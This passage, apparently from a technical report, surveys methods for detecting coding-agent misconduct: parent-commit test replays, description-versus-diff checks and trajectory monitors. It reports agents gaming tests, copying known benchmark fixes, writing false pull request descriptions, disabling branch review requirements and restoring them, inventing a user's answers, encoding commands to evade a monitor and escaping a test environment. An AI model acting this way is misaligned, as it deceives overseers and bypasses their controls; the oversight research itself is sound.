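With only 14 cases, the difference could easily be chance. The researchers estimated that, within the same projects, the odds of a break were 2.6 times as high for agent-assisted commits, but the 95% interval was 0.7 to 10.2. They calculate that a reliable answer would require about 54,000 commits.

The code already broke at least 33 of the 184 rules on the day developers wrote them, so an overseer should flag only new violations. An import rule would miss an agent that edited the authentication file without adding an import.

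### Testing the method on agent misconduct

No published study appears to have tested unusual co-changes against known agent misconduct. *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (2025) looks for commits that suddenly change a project's entropy, which it uses as a measure of complexity, but it does so to find maintenance problems. Ghimire and Damian mention an earlier method that used version history to find likely architectural violations, with a precision of about 54% to 63% on three systems. That suggests history can help find unwanted changes, but it doesn't give an error rate for detecting agents' scope violations or gamed tests.

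An experiment to fill this gap could work as follows:

1. Choose projects with at least several thousand commits, and calculate co-changes only from commits made before a cutoff date.
2. Give agents real tasks from after that date, each with a written scope, and keep the full session logs.
3. Have two people label each result as honest, gamed or out of scope without seeing its co-change scores.
4. If there are too few scope violations, add some by hand. Choose files that change about as often as those in the honest edits, or the check may succeed simply by flagging rarely edited files.
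5. Score missing and unexpected files separately, and compare both scores with a path check, an AI judge and a simple rule that flags rarely edited files.
6. Test on projects that played no part in choosing the thresholds.

About 100 bad changes would be enough to estimate the share caught to within 10 percentage points. Measuring a false-positive rate near 2% to within one point would take about 1,000 honest changes. Both figures assume the changes are largely independent, so the changes should come from many projects.

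Researchers could already do part of this by running the check on merged pull requests in AIDev's curated subset, using each project's earlier history. This would show how often the check flags work that maintainers accepted. A check that flagged a third of those pull requests would be too noisy to use, however much misconduct it caught.

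## Reading commit order, commit size and change descriptions

When an agent has made several commits, their order can show what it tried first, what it later undid, and whether it wrote the test before the fix. Co-change counts omit this order because they treat a pull request as an unordered set of files. An overseer can also compare the agent's descriptions of its work with the code.

### What the sequence of commits adds

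An edit that a later commit reverses, such as a temporary change to `settings.py`, does not appear in the final diff. These commands list the files that at least one commit changed but the final diff leaves out:

```
git log --no-renames --name-only --format= main..agent-branch | sort -u > touched.txt
git diff --no-renames --name-only main...agent-branch | sort > final.txt
comm -23 touched.txt final.txt
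```

The list misses edits that the agent made and then reversed in a file it also changed in other ways. The overseer has to read the commits one by one to find them.

A reversed edit may simply mean that the review worked. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes a pull request in which Devin changed a file that the maintainer wanted left alone. The maintainer wrote "Don't edit this file at all", but the next revision still contained some of the edit, so the maintainer had to ask again. If the agent then restored the file completely, only the commits would show that it had needed two requests to do so.

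Many branches contain only one commit, so they have no commit order to read. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) found a median of one commit in 31,268 closed agent pull requests from AIDev, compared with two in human ones. This means at least half of the agent pull requests had a single commit.

The agent may not have made every commit in its pull request. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) covers 3,940 merged pull requests from four agents. On average, the agent made 78.8% of the commits in a pull request, and it made all of them in only 54.1% of the pull requests. An overseer should check the author of each commit before blaming or crediting the agent for it.

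The overseer also needs to know when review began, to separate the agent's first attempt from its response to review. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) uses the opening of the pull request as the start of review for most agents. GitHub Copilot usually opens a pull request before it has changed any files, so for Copilot the study uses the moment when the agent requests a review or marks the work as ready.

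### Running a new test on the parent commit

A passing test is good evidence of a fix only if the same test failed before the fix. To find out, the overseer runs the agent's new test on the old code, meaning the parent of the agent's first commit:

1. Make one copy of the project as it was before the agent's work and another with the finished change.
2. Copy the new test, and any data files it needs, into the old copy. Leave out the agent's changes to the program.
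3. Run the test on the old copy. It should fail, and the error should match the reported bug.
4. Run it on the new copy, where it should pass.
5. Repeat both runs several times, and set aside any test whose result varies.

For the parser, the commands are:

```
git worktree add --detach ../before $(git merge-base main agent-branch)
git worktree add --detach ../after agent-branch
git -C ../before checkout agent-branch -- tests/test_dates.py
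(cd ../before && python -m pytest tests/test_dates.py)
(cd ../after && python -m pytest tests/test_dates.py)
```

Each run must import the code from its own folder. If both runs share a Python environment with the project already installed, they may test the same version without any warning.

There are four possible outcomes:

| On the old code | With the change | What it suggests | Other explanations |
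|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The test detects something that the change fixed | The test imports a function that did not exist before |
| Passes | Passes | The test does not detect the bug | The test protects behaviour that already worked |
| Fails | Fails | The fix or the test is wrong | A package is missing, or the test expects a different output format |
| Passes | Fails | The change broke something | The maintainer wanted that behaviour to change |

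Researchers call the first outcome fail-to-pass, and *SWT-Bench* (2024) names the other three in the same way. These labels describe how a test behaves on two particular versions of the code (*StatePortal*, 2026), so the overseer has to repeat the runs when the agent pushes a new version.

**If the test fails on the old code and passes with the change**, that is the desired result, but it shows only that the test is sensitive to the change, not that the fix is sound. An agent that hard-coded 29 February 2024 would get the same result from a test of that date. The reason for the first failure also matters, because the tests may not have run at all. In an example from *SWE-Factory* (2025), a patch added a function called `to_bool`, which the updated tests imported. On the old code, the missing function stopped the test program before it ran any tests. With the patch, all 21 tests passed, including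 any that had nothing to do with the new function.

A test that passes on both the old and the new code may have nothing to do with the bug, but people write such tests too. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) found that some tests developers wrote for real fixes passed both times.

Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, classified 435 failed tests that AI tools had written to reproduce known bugs. One had sound logic but expected two names in the opposite order. Another never ran because the test program did not recognise an option. Both would fail before and after the bug was fixed, so an overseer would learn nothing about the fix from either failure.

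A new test rarely **passes on the parent commit and then fails on the change**, since an agent would normally notice its own test failing, but this pattern is useful for finding damage. Meta generates tests that behave this way to catch new bugs, and *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) reports that engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss the false alarms. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) notes that an old test may also stop working because someone renamed a function it uses. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that added four valid tests to a project that also checked the summary of its own test results. The new tests changed the totals, so the older check failed.

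Running the original tests on the new code is worthwhile even when the agent was allowed to edit them. *Impact Is Not Invalidation* (2026) does this because projects with automated checks rarely merge a change that leaves an unedited test failing, so most visible breaks are in tests that the author updated in the same commit. The researchers ran every test ten times on each version and discarded any with inconsistent results.

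### How often agents' tests miss the bug

*Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) applied the parent-commit test to the checks that OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol ran while fixing 110 real bugs. Of the 2,548 passing checks that could be compared, 46.0% also passed on the original buggy code. In 23.8% of runs without extra prompting, the agent submitted a patch and had passing checks, but none of those checks could detect the bug. The checks included existing tests and temporary scripts, so the figures may differ for tests that an agent commits.

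Xu and Wu also ran each check on the developer's own fix. Of the 1,377 checks that failed on the buggy code and passed on the agent's version, 26.9% also failed on the developer's fix. Those checks depended on details of the agent's solution, so if a maintainer merged one as a permanent test, it might later block a good alternative. An overseer rarely has a second fix for comparison, but can ask whether the task required everything the test asserts.

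In another part of the experiment, the researchers told the agent whether each check would also have passed on the buggy code. The share of runs with no useful check fell to 13.6%, compared with 21.4% when the agent received only a general reminder to consider its evidence. The agent collected better evidence, but the share of bugs it fixed barely changed, at 66.8% with the feedback and 66.0% with the reminder.

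Adding the results of these replays to basic information about the task still improved predictions of which patches were correct, raising the AUC from 0.521, close to chance, to 0.694. The median replay took 11 seconds, so an overseer could run the parent-commit test on every pull request described as a bug fix. A single run of each test is not enough, because in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), a stricter check rejected about a quarter of the apparent fail-to-pass results from pull requests.

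### Tangled commits

An unauthorized edit is easier to overlook in a tangled commit, which mixes unrelated changes, but tangling is too common to be a warning sign by itself. *Atomizer* (2026) cites earlier studies in which between 11% and 40% of commits were tangled. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that nearly 40% of the agent pull requests it studied combined several tasks.

*A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020) estimates that only 22% to 38% of the changed lines in bug-fixing commits contribute to the fix. Much of the rest is tests and documentation. An overseer who flagged every commit in which most changed lines weren't part of the fix would flag most bug fixes.

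Splitting a tangled change before reviewing it is more useful than reviewing it whole. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled experiment in which people answered questions about a change more accurately when they saw related edits grouped together.

Splitting a patch into commits has to respect dependencies between edits. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a patch replaces `local` with `sqlite` in a program's list of storage systems and also changes the default from `local` to `sqlite`. If these edits go into different commits, the program crashes after the first commit, whichever edit it contains. When they tried four existing splitting methods on 131 agent patches, between 20.6% and 37.4% of the resulting histories had at least one version that would not run.

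Commits where the program doesn't run also make it harder to use `git bisect`, which searches a history for the commit that introduced a fault. It tests a commit near the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the fault, and repeats. With 16 commits, it needs about four tests if the program runs at each commit tested.

### Scoring the risk of a change

Researchers have long tried to predict which commits will introduce bugs. The best-known model, by Kamei and colleagues, uses 14 measurements in five groups, which *Raise or Check?* (2026) lists as diffusion, size, purpose, history and developer experience. To train such a model, researchers need past commits known to have caused bugs. *KG-Commit* (2026) describes the usual method of finding them, which is to trace the lines corrected in later bug fixes back to the commits that probably introduced the fault.

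Diffusion means how widely a change spreads over the project. One measure of it is entropy, calculated from the share *p* of the changed lines that falls in each of *n* files:

H = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ log₂ *p*ₙ)

If the agent changes 18 lines in `dates.py` and two in `settings.py`, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and H is about 0.47. Ten changed lines in each file would give an H of 1, the maximum for two files. The edit that lengthens the login session would barely raise the score, because the model measures how edits are distributed across the files, not what they do.

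Several of the features also mean something different when the author is an agent:

| Group | Typical features | With an agent as author |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Files and folders changed, entropy | Largely keeps its meaning |
| Size | Lines added and deleted | Still indicates the work of reviewing, but not the effort of writing |
| Purpose | Whether the change fixes a bug | Less reliable if the model takes it from the agent's own message |
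| History | Time since the last change, number of earlier authors | Rapid agent commits shorten the gaps, and one account can cover many sessions |
| Experience | The author's earlier changes, overall and in this part of the project | Loses most of its meaning |

Experience is the least useful of these because it assumes that a person learns from working on the project. An agent's account can accumulate thousands of commits while the company replaces the model behind it, and a new session may start with no memory of earlier ones. If the agent commits under a developer's name, the risk model will count that developer's experience as the agent's.

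The history and purpose features need new baselines for agents. Pham and Ghaleb found that, among new files that a later pull request changed, the median time before that change was less than a day for files agents had added and more than three weeks for files humans had added. For the purpose feature, Khosravani and Mockus found bug-fix keywords in 55.4% of Claude Code's commits, 1.32 times the rate for human commits in the same projects.

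A risk model can work without information about the author. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) built one for Amazon's Prime Video from 2,980 commits, of which 149 had caused incidents. It used only properties of the change and reached a precision of 0.926 and a recall of 0.788 (an F1 of 0.846). F1 fell to 0.565 when the model used only the size and number of edits, and to 0.809 when it used only the structure of the code, such as its branching and nesting. Removing the size features from the full model made almost no difference.

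This is a reason to prefer code structure to line counts when assessing agent commits, although the model predicts outages rather than misconduct. The model may also perform worse in real use than in testing, because ordinary cross-validation lets a model learn from commits made after the ones it scores.

Agent authorship alone is not a good reason to flag a change as risky. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number from humans and found that the agents' work was about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely, though most of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison is limited because it excludes work that maintainers rejected and because agents tend to get narrower tasks.

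### A tidy history may come after the work

So far, commit order has served as a proxy for the order in which the agent worked. But an agent can finish all its edits and then divide them into commits, without rewriting anything it has published. *AtomicCommitBench* (Lin, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested how well agents can do this. It used 800 sequences of two to eight consecutive commits from ten Python projects, each sequence by a single developer, and squashed each sequence into one patch. The agents saw the patch and the code before it, but not the original history. They had to assign each hunk (a block of neighbouring changed lines) to a commit and put the commits in order.

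Making a history that Git could apply was easy, and every method except random grouping did so almost perfectly. Matching the developers' grouping was harder. The measure was the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groups and about 0 for chance:

| Method | Agreement with the developers' grouping |
|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 0.46 |
| Claude Code with GLM-5 | 0.43 |
| One commit per file | 0.34 |
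| Claude Code with MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.31 |
| Claude Code with Kimi K2.5 | 0.29 |

The agents tended to group unrelated edits in the same file and to attach tests to the nearest change instead of the one they supported. A low score doesn't always mean a bad history, because developers can reasonably divide the same work in different ways.

Lin and colleagues therefore added a check that does not depend on the original grouping. They undid one commit at a time and recorded which tests broke. In a well-divided history, each broken test should be traceable to a single commit. In the 151 cases where the check was possible, this was true of 91.7% of the failures for GPT-5.4 and 92.2% for the developers' own histories.

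These models are already several generations old, and newer work has produced tidier results. Jiang and colleagues' method, RucTangle, checks that the project's tests still load after every commit and has an agent revise the plan if they don't. All 131 of its histories passed this check, with a median of eight commits each. It averaged less than five minutes per patch with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a relatively light model.

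A clean series of commits is therefore weak evidence of how the work went. If the test comes before the fix, the agent may have worked in that order, or it may have arranged the commits that way at the end. The parent-commit test avoids this problem because it depends on the code, not on the order of the commits.

Composing a history after the work is done is also legitimate. Lin and colleagues point out that commits made during a session can record misunderstandings and false starts that make the finished change harder to read. Those false starts are useful to an overseer, so the agent should push its commits as it works, even if it later publishes a tidy version on a second branch.

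### Comparing the description with the diff

A reviewer usually reads the pull request description first and may rely on it to decide which parts of the diff need attention. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with changes in 23,247 agent pull requests from AIDev and rated 406 of them (1.7%) as highly inconsistent.

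They also read 974 pull requests by hand and found 432 whose descriptions were partly or wholly wrong. The most common problem, in 45.4% of the 432, was that the description claimed a change the agent had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% had placeholder or incomplete text. These proportions may not hold for agent pull requests in general, since the researchers had used their own score to pick out 374 of the 974 as suspicious.

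Copilot had the highest inconsistency rate, at 8.7%, and in 74% of its problem cases the description claimed changes that were missing from the diff. Many of these may be unfinished work, because Copilot opens its pull requests before changing any files. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check first that the diff isn't empty, and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress).

### How the inconsistency score works

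The score combines three measures, each between 0 (no match) and 1 (a full match):

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

Scope compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed. File types checks claims such as "added tests" against the kinds of file in the diff. Task type checks whether the wording suits the label on the task, such as bug fix or documentation. The program flags any pull request that scores below 0.61. If each measure either matches fully or fails completely, some of the possible results are:

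| What is wrong | Calculation | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 | 1.00 | No |
| File types only | 0.3 + 0 + 0.3 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Scope only | 0 + 0.4 + 0.3 | 0.70 | No |
| Task type only | 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 | 0.70 | No |
| Scope and task type | 0 + 0.4 + 0 | 0.40 | Yes |

A completely false claim about file types is enough to trigger a flag. But if everything else matches, the file-type measure has to fall below 0.025, so a description with one true and one false claim about file types would probably pass. Gong and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.61 because it worked best on their labelled sample, and in cross-validation the best value averaged 0.606. At a slightly lower threshold of 0.60, even a completely false claim about file types would not trigger a flag by itself.

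A complete scope mismatch never triggers a flag by itself, which is a serious gap for an overseer looking for unauthorized changes. Suppose the agent describes its change as "Fix leap-year parsing and add a test" but has also lengthened the login session. The description is a reasonable length for a small change, the diff includes a test, and the task was a bug fix. The score would therefore be close to 1, even though the description omits the edit the maintainer most needs to know about.

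On 600 pull requests labelled by hand, the score had a precision of 0.742 and a recall of 0.548. Those figures fit a sample with 42 misleading descriptions, in which the program flagged 31 pull requests, 23 of them correctly. If the same rates held for the whole dataset, where the program flagged 406 pull requests, about 550 descriptions would be misleading, or 2.4% of the total. The real number could be higher, because the researchers sampled from different score ranges, which probably overrepresented low-scoring pull requests.

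Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Much of that gap comes from Copilot, which wrote more than half of the flagged ones and had only 3.4% of those accepted. Without Copilot, the rates are about 62% and 83%. Maintainers merged most of the other agents' flagged pull requests, so an overseer can't assume that ordinary review will stop a change with a misleading description.

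### Similar wording and accurate claims

Pham and Ghaleb measured how closely agents' descriptions match their work, and their results look more reassuring. Agents' individual commit messages matched better than humans' did, with a median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68, but their summaries of whole pull requests matched slightly worse, at 0.86 against 0.88. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) found in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* that agents' descriptions resembled their diffs as closely as human ones did, or slightly more closely.

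These studies measure similarity of wording or meaning, not accuracy. A false description such as "The session timeout is unchanged" is very similar in topic to a diff that changes the timeout. Pham and Ghaleb's score for whole pull requests compares the description with the commit messages, not the code, so an agent that made the same false claim in both would score well. When Gong and colleagues tried a similarity model as a detector, it flagged 60% of all pull requests, and its precision on the labelled sample was only 0.083.

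A language model can compare a commit message with the code more directly. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025) tested six open models on commit messages altered to contradict the code. When the models were asked to reason step by step, a larger share of their flags were correct, but they missed more of the contradictions. Showing them the surrounding code helped the larger models but sometimes made the smaller ones perform worse.

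The overseer, or an AI judge, should compare the description and the diff in both directions. The first check looks for code that supports each claim in the description, which catches changes the agent claimed but did not make. The second looks for a sentence in the description that accounts for each hunk of the diff, which would expose the edit to `settings.py`. The two checks should raise separate alarms, because in a weighted average a good match on one can hide a failure on the other. The second will produce more false alarms, since a short, honest description won't mention every small edit, so it makes sense to begin with sensitive files and changes in behaviour.

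A message can also describe an edit correctly but justify it with a false reason. In one of Jiang and colleagues' cases, an agent had made eight tests fail by deleting code that added line breaks to a program's help text. In its message for that commit, RucTangle wrote that the line breaks were "redundant" because other code already handled them. In one attempt, a second agent, assigned to fix the fault, found the deleted code and repeatedly proposed restoring it. But it kept going back to the message, began to doubt the tests, and ran out of steps without changing anything. Like AI judges, reviewers should read the diff and the test results before the agent's explanation.

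## Comparing the diff with the record of the agent's session

An agent can break the rules of its task and still submit a correct diff with an accurate description. To find this kind of misconduct, an overseer needs the trajectory, the full log of the agent's session.

### What the final diff leaves out

Suppose an agent has fixed the leap-year bug with the correct rule. Its trajectory might look like this:

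| Step | What the agent did | Visible in the final diff? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read `dates.py` and its test | No |
| 2 | Found a finished fix for the same bug on the web | No |
| 3 | Copied the leap-year rule into `dates.py` | The rule is, but not where it came from |
| 4 | Lengthened the login session in `settings.py`, then changed it back | No |
| 5 | Ran the tests, which passed | No |
| 6 | Edited `dates.py` again | Yes |
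| 7 | Committed with an option that skips the project's local checks | No |
| 8 | Reported that all tests pass | No |

The diff shows a good fix in one file. Only the trajectory shows that the agent copied the fix, briefly changed a security setting, and ran the tests on an earlier version of the code than the one it committed. The history also doesn't show that the agent skipped the local checks in step 7, because Git doesn't record when a commit skips them.

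In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) measured how often an agent fixed its own errors before committing code. The study used a 21,000-line program written entirely by Claude, for which most of the session transcripts survive. Leith searched the transcripts for a failing test run followed by an edit and then a passing run of the same tests. In 15 of 105 cases where the agent had written code (14.3%), it introduced an error and fixed it before any commit. Eight of the errors were in the tests, four were in the program, and three were tests the agent had forgotten to update after a correct change.

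These were ordinary corrections, but an agent could undo an unauthorized edit in the same way. The search results also need interpreting, because Claude sometimes broke the code on purpose to check that a test would fail, which produces the same pattern of failure, edit and success. Leith had a language model read and classify each case, then checked the ones it classed as errors. Some transcripts were missing because the tool deletes them after 30 days by default, so an overseer should copy them elsewhere before then.

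The trajectory can also mislead an overseer who reads only the agent's requests. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 sessions that one developer ran with GitHub Copilot over about five months. Of 3,548 requests to edit a file, 40 (1.1%) failed or never finished. A tool that logged each edit when the agent requested it would list changes that never happened. The overseer should match each request with its result and use the diff to check what the files finally contain.

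### Correct patches that the agent looked up

Many coding benchmarks use real bugs that somebody has already fixed, so an agent may be able to find the fix instead of working it out. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit of this behaviour by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. An AI auditor read 731 sessions in which Claude Opus 4.8 attempted tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of this kind. The auditor saw each task and the full record of the session, but not whether the agent had passed.

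It concluded that 63% of the successful fixes came from retrieving the known answer. In 57% of the sessions, the agent found the merged fix or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched its copy of the repository and found the later commit that fixed the bug.

Checks on the diff are almost useless here because the patch closely matches the one the maintainers accepted. It will usually pass held-out tests, stay within the task and contain no special cases.

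To see how much the lookups had raised the scores, the researchers removed the repository's history and blocked most internet access. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes were lookups, it solved about 55% of all tasks that way. Its score fell by only 14 points, so it could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer.

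The exact figures depend on the set-up. Cursor's copies of the benchmark predated a change that removed later commits from the repositories, and agents looked for answers more often when their instructions told them to work without stopping. Jain also gives no error rate for the auditor.

Whether looking up an existing fix counts as gaming depends on the task. The benchmark is meant to test whether an agent can fix a bug itself, so copying the fix defeats its purpose. In an ordinary project, searching the history is good practice, and a maintainer may welcome a fix that another project has already tested. The overseer can find the lookup in the session record, but needs the written scope to decide whether it was allowed.

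*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an honest and a dishonest session that both earned full marks. The task was to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. In one session, the agent wrote a program that compared the records. In the other, it found the benchmark's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. A check on the final answers alone could not have told the two submissions apart.

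### How well a monitor detects gaming

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, tested how much a monitor depends on the agent's written reasoning. They collected 3,632 trajectories in which agents had passed a task's tests by a trick, and 2,352 from ordinary successful runs. The tasks covered system administration, machine learning, programming and security. To get enough tricks, the researchers had prompted the agents to look for ways to pass without solving the task.

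GPT-5.4 then gave each trajectory a suspicion score between 0 and 1. It scored the gamed ones in three versions:

| What the monitor saw of the gamed session | AUC | Gamed sessions caught at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning and actions | 0.97 | 82% |
| Actions, with mentions of hacking edited out of the reasoning | 0.95 | 62% |
| Actions and their results only | 0.92 | 44% |

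As with the authorship detectors, AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random gamed session scores higher than a random honest one. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible alarm threshold.

Without the reasoning, the monitor's AUC fell only from 0.97 to 0.92, but the share of gaming it caught at a 5% false-positive rate nearly halved. The AUC fell less because it covers every threshold, including ones that would flag half of all honest sessions, which no overseer would choose. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sessions are gamed. At a 5% false-positive rate, the monitor raises 49 false alarms with or without the reasoning. It catches about 16 gamed sessions with the reasoning and about 9 without it, so the share of alarms that are correct falls from 25% to 15%.

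The 44% figure may not apply to a monitor that never sees reasoning. The honest sessions had an identical average score in all three comparisons, so the monitor apparently saw their reasoning each time. An action-only monitor would have to judge honest sessions without reasoning too, which could raise or lower its false-positive rate.

When the researchers edited the reasoning, detection fell most for tricks that resemble honest work, such as using a method that is far too simple but happens to pass the tests. Detection from the actions alone also varied by model, with an AUC of 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's tricks and 0.95 for GPT-5.4's.

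### Why another judge did worse than chance

Zheng and colleagues got a very different result with trajectories from three other benchmarks. They gave a language model the task, the trajectory and the final score, and asked it to answer yes or no to whether the agent had gamed the task. Its accuracy was 36.4%. When its verdict was decided by the majority of three attempts, the model missed 65% of the gamed sessions and flagged 62.5% of the honest ones.

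The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Bercovich and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gamed sessions | Agents had a prompt asking for tricks | Some agents gamed the task unprompted |
| What counted as gaming | Passing the tests by a trick | Also failed attempts to use a forbidden route |
| Who labelled the sessions | A language model, with some human checks | People |
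| Evidence behind the labels | Mainly the trajectory and the test result | Also the grader's code, its output and the environment's settings |
| The judge's answer | A score | Yes or no |

The first experiment was probably too easy. Agents told to cheat may discuss it more openly than agents that cheat unprompted. Language models also did most of the labelling from the same trajectories that the monitor read, so they may have missed the same things it did.

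In the second experiment, the human annotators had evidence that the judge lacked. For example, an agent's command might look like an attack on the grader, but the annotators could see from the grader's code that the command had no effect. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a trajectory alone does not contain enough information for reliable detection.

Missing evidence doesn't fully explain the judge's low score. The reported rates imply about as many honest sessions as gamed ones, so a judge guessing at random would be right about half the time. A score well below that suggests that the judge and the annotators disagreed about what counts as gaming. In one case, an agent that could not write to a protected folder got around the restriction through an unguarded service that managed its environment. The grader rejected the result and gave it no marks. The annotators still counted the attempt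 as a violation, but a judge that saw the zero mark might not have counted it.

The choice of honest sessions may also have mattered. People had labelled only 456 of more than 31,000 available sessions, and 69% of the labelled ones contained gaming. If the researchers picked sessions that looked suspicious, the honest ones among them would be unusually hard to recognize as honest.

BenchShield also collects evidence from the systems around the agent, such as what reached the grader and where the score came from. In a separate test of 144 runs, it reached a verdict on 126 and was right on 121, which is 96% of the runs it decided and 84% of all runs. The runs were reference solutions, guided honest attempts and replays of known tricks, so the 96% is not directly comparable with the judge's 36.4%.

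Bercovich and colleagues' result shows that a monitor can do well when gaming is obvious from the trajectory. For less obvious cases, the overseer should also give the monitor the tests, their results, the settings for automated checks and the written scope. The monitor should read the whole session, because agents in Zheng and colleagues' sample typically first tried gaming about 60% of the way through. A tool that read only 2 MiB of each log would have missed 48.1% of the data in Khan and K S's sessions.

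### Monitoring in everyday use

OpenAI runs one of the largest systems for monitoring coding agents, covering about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. Most of the rest comes from unusual or local set-ups. When OpenAI first described the system, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most capable model. The monitor received a record of everything the agent had seen and done, including its reasoning, and people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

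IT Brief UK reports that the system reviewed tens of millions of trajectories in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from staff testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest alert level, which is for conduct such as coherent scheming.

The monitor caught agents encoding commands to avoid detection, calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. In one case, an automated process had sent a model hundreds of messages asking for the time, and the model began replying with instructions that would have made another AI system delete files.

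The monitor flagged at most about one in 10,000 sessions, but this is not the rate of misconduct, since nobody knows how many cases it missed. It flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but employees report only what they notice, so this is weak evidence that it catches well-hidden misconduct.

One objection to the system is that a model should not monitor itself, since a scheming model might not report its own misconduct. An OpenAI researcher working on the system agreed that this was a concern and that the company needed to measure collusion. The researcher argued that using the most capable model was still the best choice for now, partly because most misconduct seen so far came from agents too eager to finish a task or appear to have finished it. Several monitors, including older models, also check each trajectory.

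Another critic asked how the monitor would perform against an agent deliberately trying to evade it. The researcher replied that the agent would first have to plan the evasion, and the monitor would probably see the plan in the agent's reasoning. The argument is reasonable while agents reason openly, but it depends on the monitor having access to that reasoning, and removing it nearly halved detection in Bercovich and colleagues' test.

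A later incident showed that trajectories can contain false information. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) cites an independent review that found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. An overseer should therefore check important actions in a trajectory against a record kept by another system, such as a server's log.

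Researchers outside the AI companies looked for two kinds of misconduct in 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and others from their own work. The first was overselling, where the agent describes its work to the user more favorably than the evidence supports. The second was weakening a check or review without permission. Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a detailed rubric, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against the rating in every case that Opus had rated severe.

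In SWE-chat, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling and 1.9% contained severe weakening of review. "Severe" meant that the conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching the main branch. In one session, an agent's pull request needed an approving review and a passing automated check. The agent switched off both requirements, merged its own work, which triggered an automatic deployment, and then switched the requirements back on. The diff would show only the code, and anyone who inspected the branch's settings afterwards would find both requirements on.

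Another agent tried 16 times to ask the user a question, but the tool for asking was broken and returned an empty answer each time. The agent invented the user's answers, wrote them up as decisions and committed the document. Without the session record, a reviewer would have no reason to doubt the document.

Under the rubric, a bypass counted as authorized only if the user knew about it. "Commit this" does not give the agent permission to skip the checks, but "yes" does if the agent has just explained which check is failing and asked whether to skip it. An overseer could apply the same rule to any exception to a written scope.

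The two percentages are rough. One user accounted for nearly half of the severe cases of weakened review, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules. Many other sessions had no review process for the agent to weaken. The judges also found omissions harder to detect than false statements, because they had to search the whole transcript to confirm that something was missing.

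### Checking agents' claims against the record

Most false claims are not severe, and many are probably mistakes. Leith split Claude's responses into separate statements and had two language models check them against the code, the history and the transcripts. The table gives the results from one of the two, which agreed closely:

| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| A single fact, such as the number of passing tests | 94.3% |
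| An explanation of how the code works | 91.1% |
| A diagnosis of what caused a problem | 89.3% |
| A proposed fix | 79.4% |

The last figure understates accuracy because it counts as inaccurate the proposals that the user chose not to adopt. Without those proposals, accuracy is 93.4%. Leaving proposed fixes aside, between a fifth and a quarter of responses contained at least one error. In one, Claude told the user that a missing file was in a separate part of its environment, but the file had never existed because every attempt to create it had failed.

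This evidence comes from one project, so other agents and projects may have different error rates. But it shows that an overseer can't treat the agent's explanation as a reliable summary of its session, even when there is no sign of deception.

Khan and K S studied whether agents had checked their work. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human message to the next, and found 893 in which the agent edited code. They then used a set of rules to look for a successful check after the last edit in each of these episodes. A check could be a test, a build, a run of the changed program or a look at the page in a browser.

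The rules found no such check in 25.1% of these episodes. One of the researchers then reviewed 30 episodes from each group and found that 83.3% of the "unverified" labels and 96.7% of the "verified" labels were right. The corrected estimate is:

0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 ≈ 0.234

About 23.4% of code-editing episodes ended without independent verification (95% interval 17.1% to 35.7%). The first version of the rules gave 42.1%, mainly because it missed informal checks. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of the checks that agents ran, so an overseer who searched only for test commands would also miss the informal checks and overestimate how many episodes were unverified.

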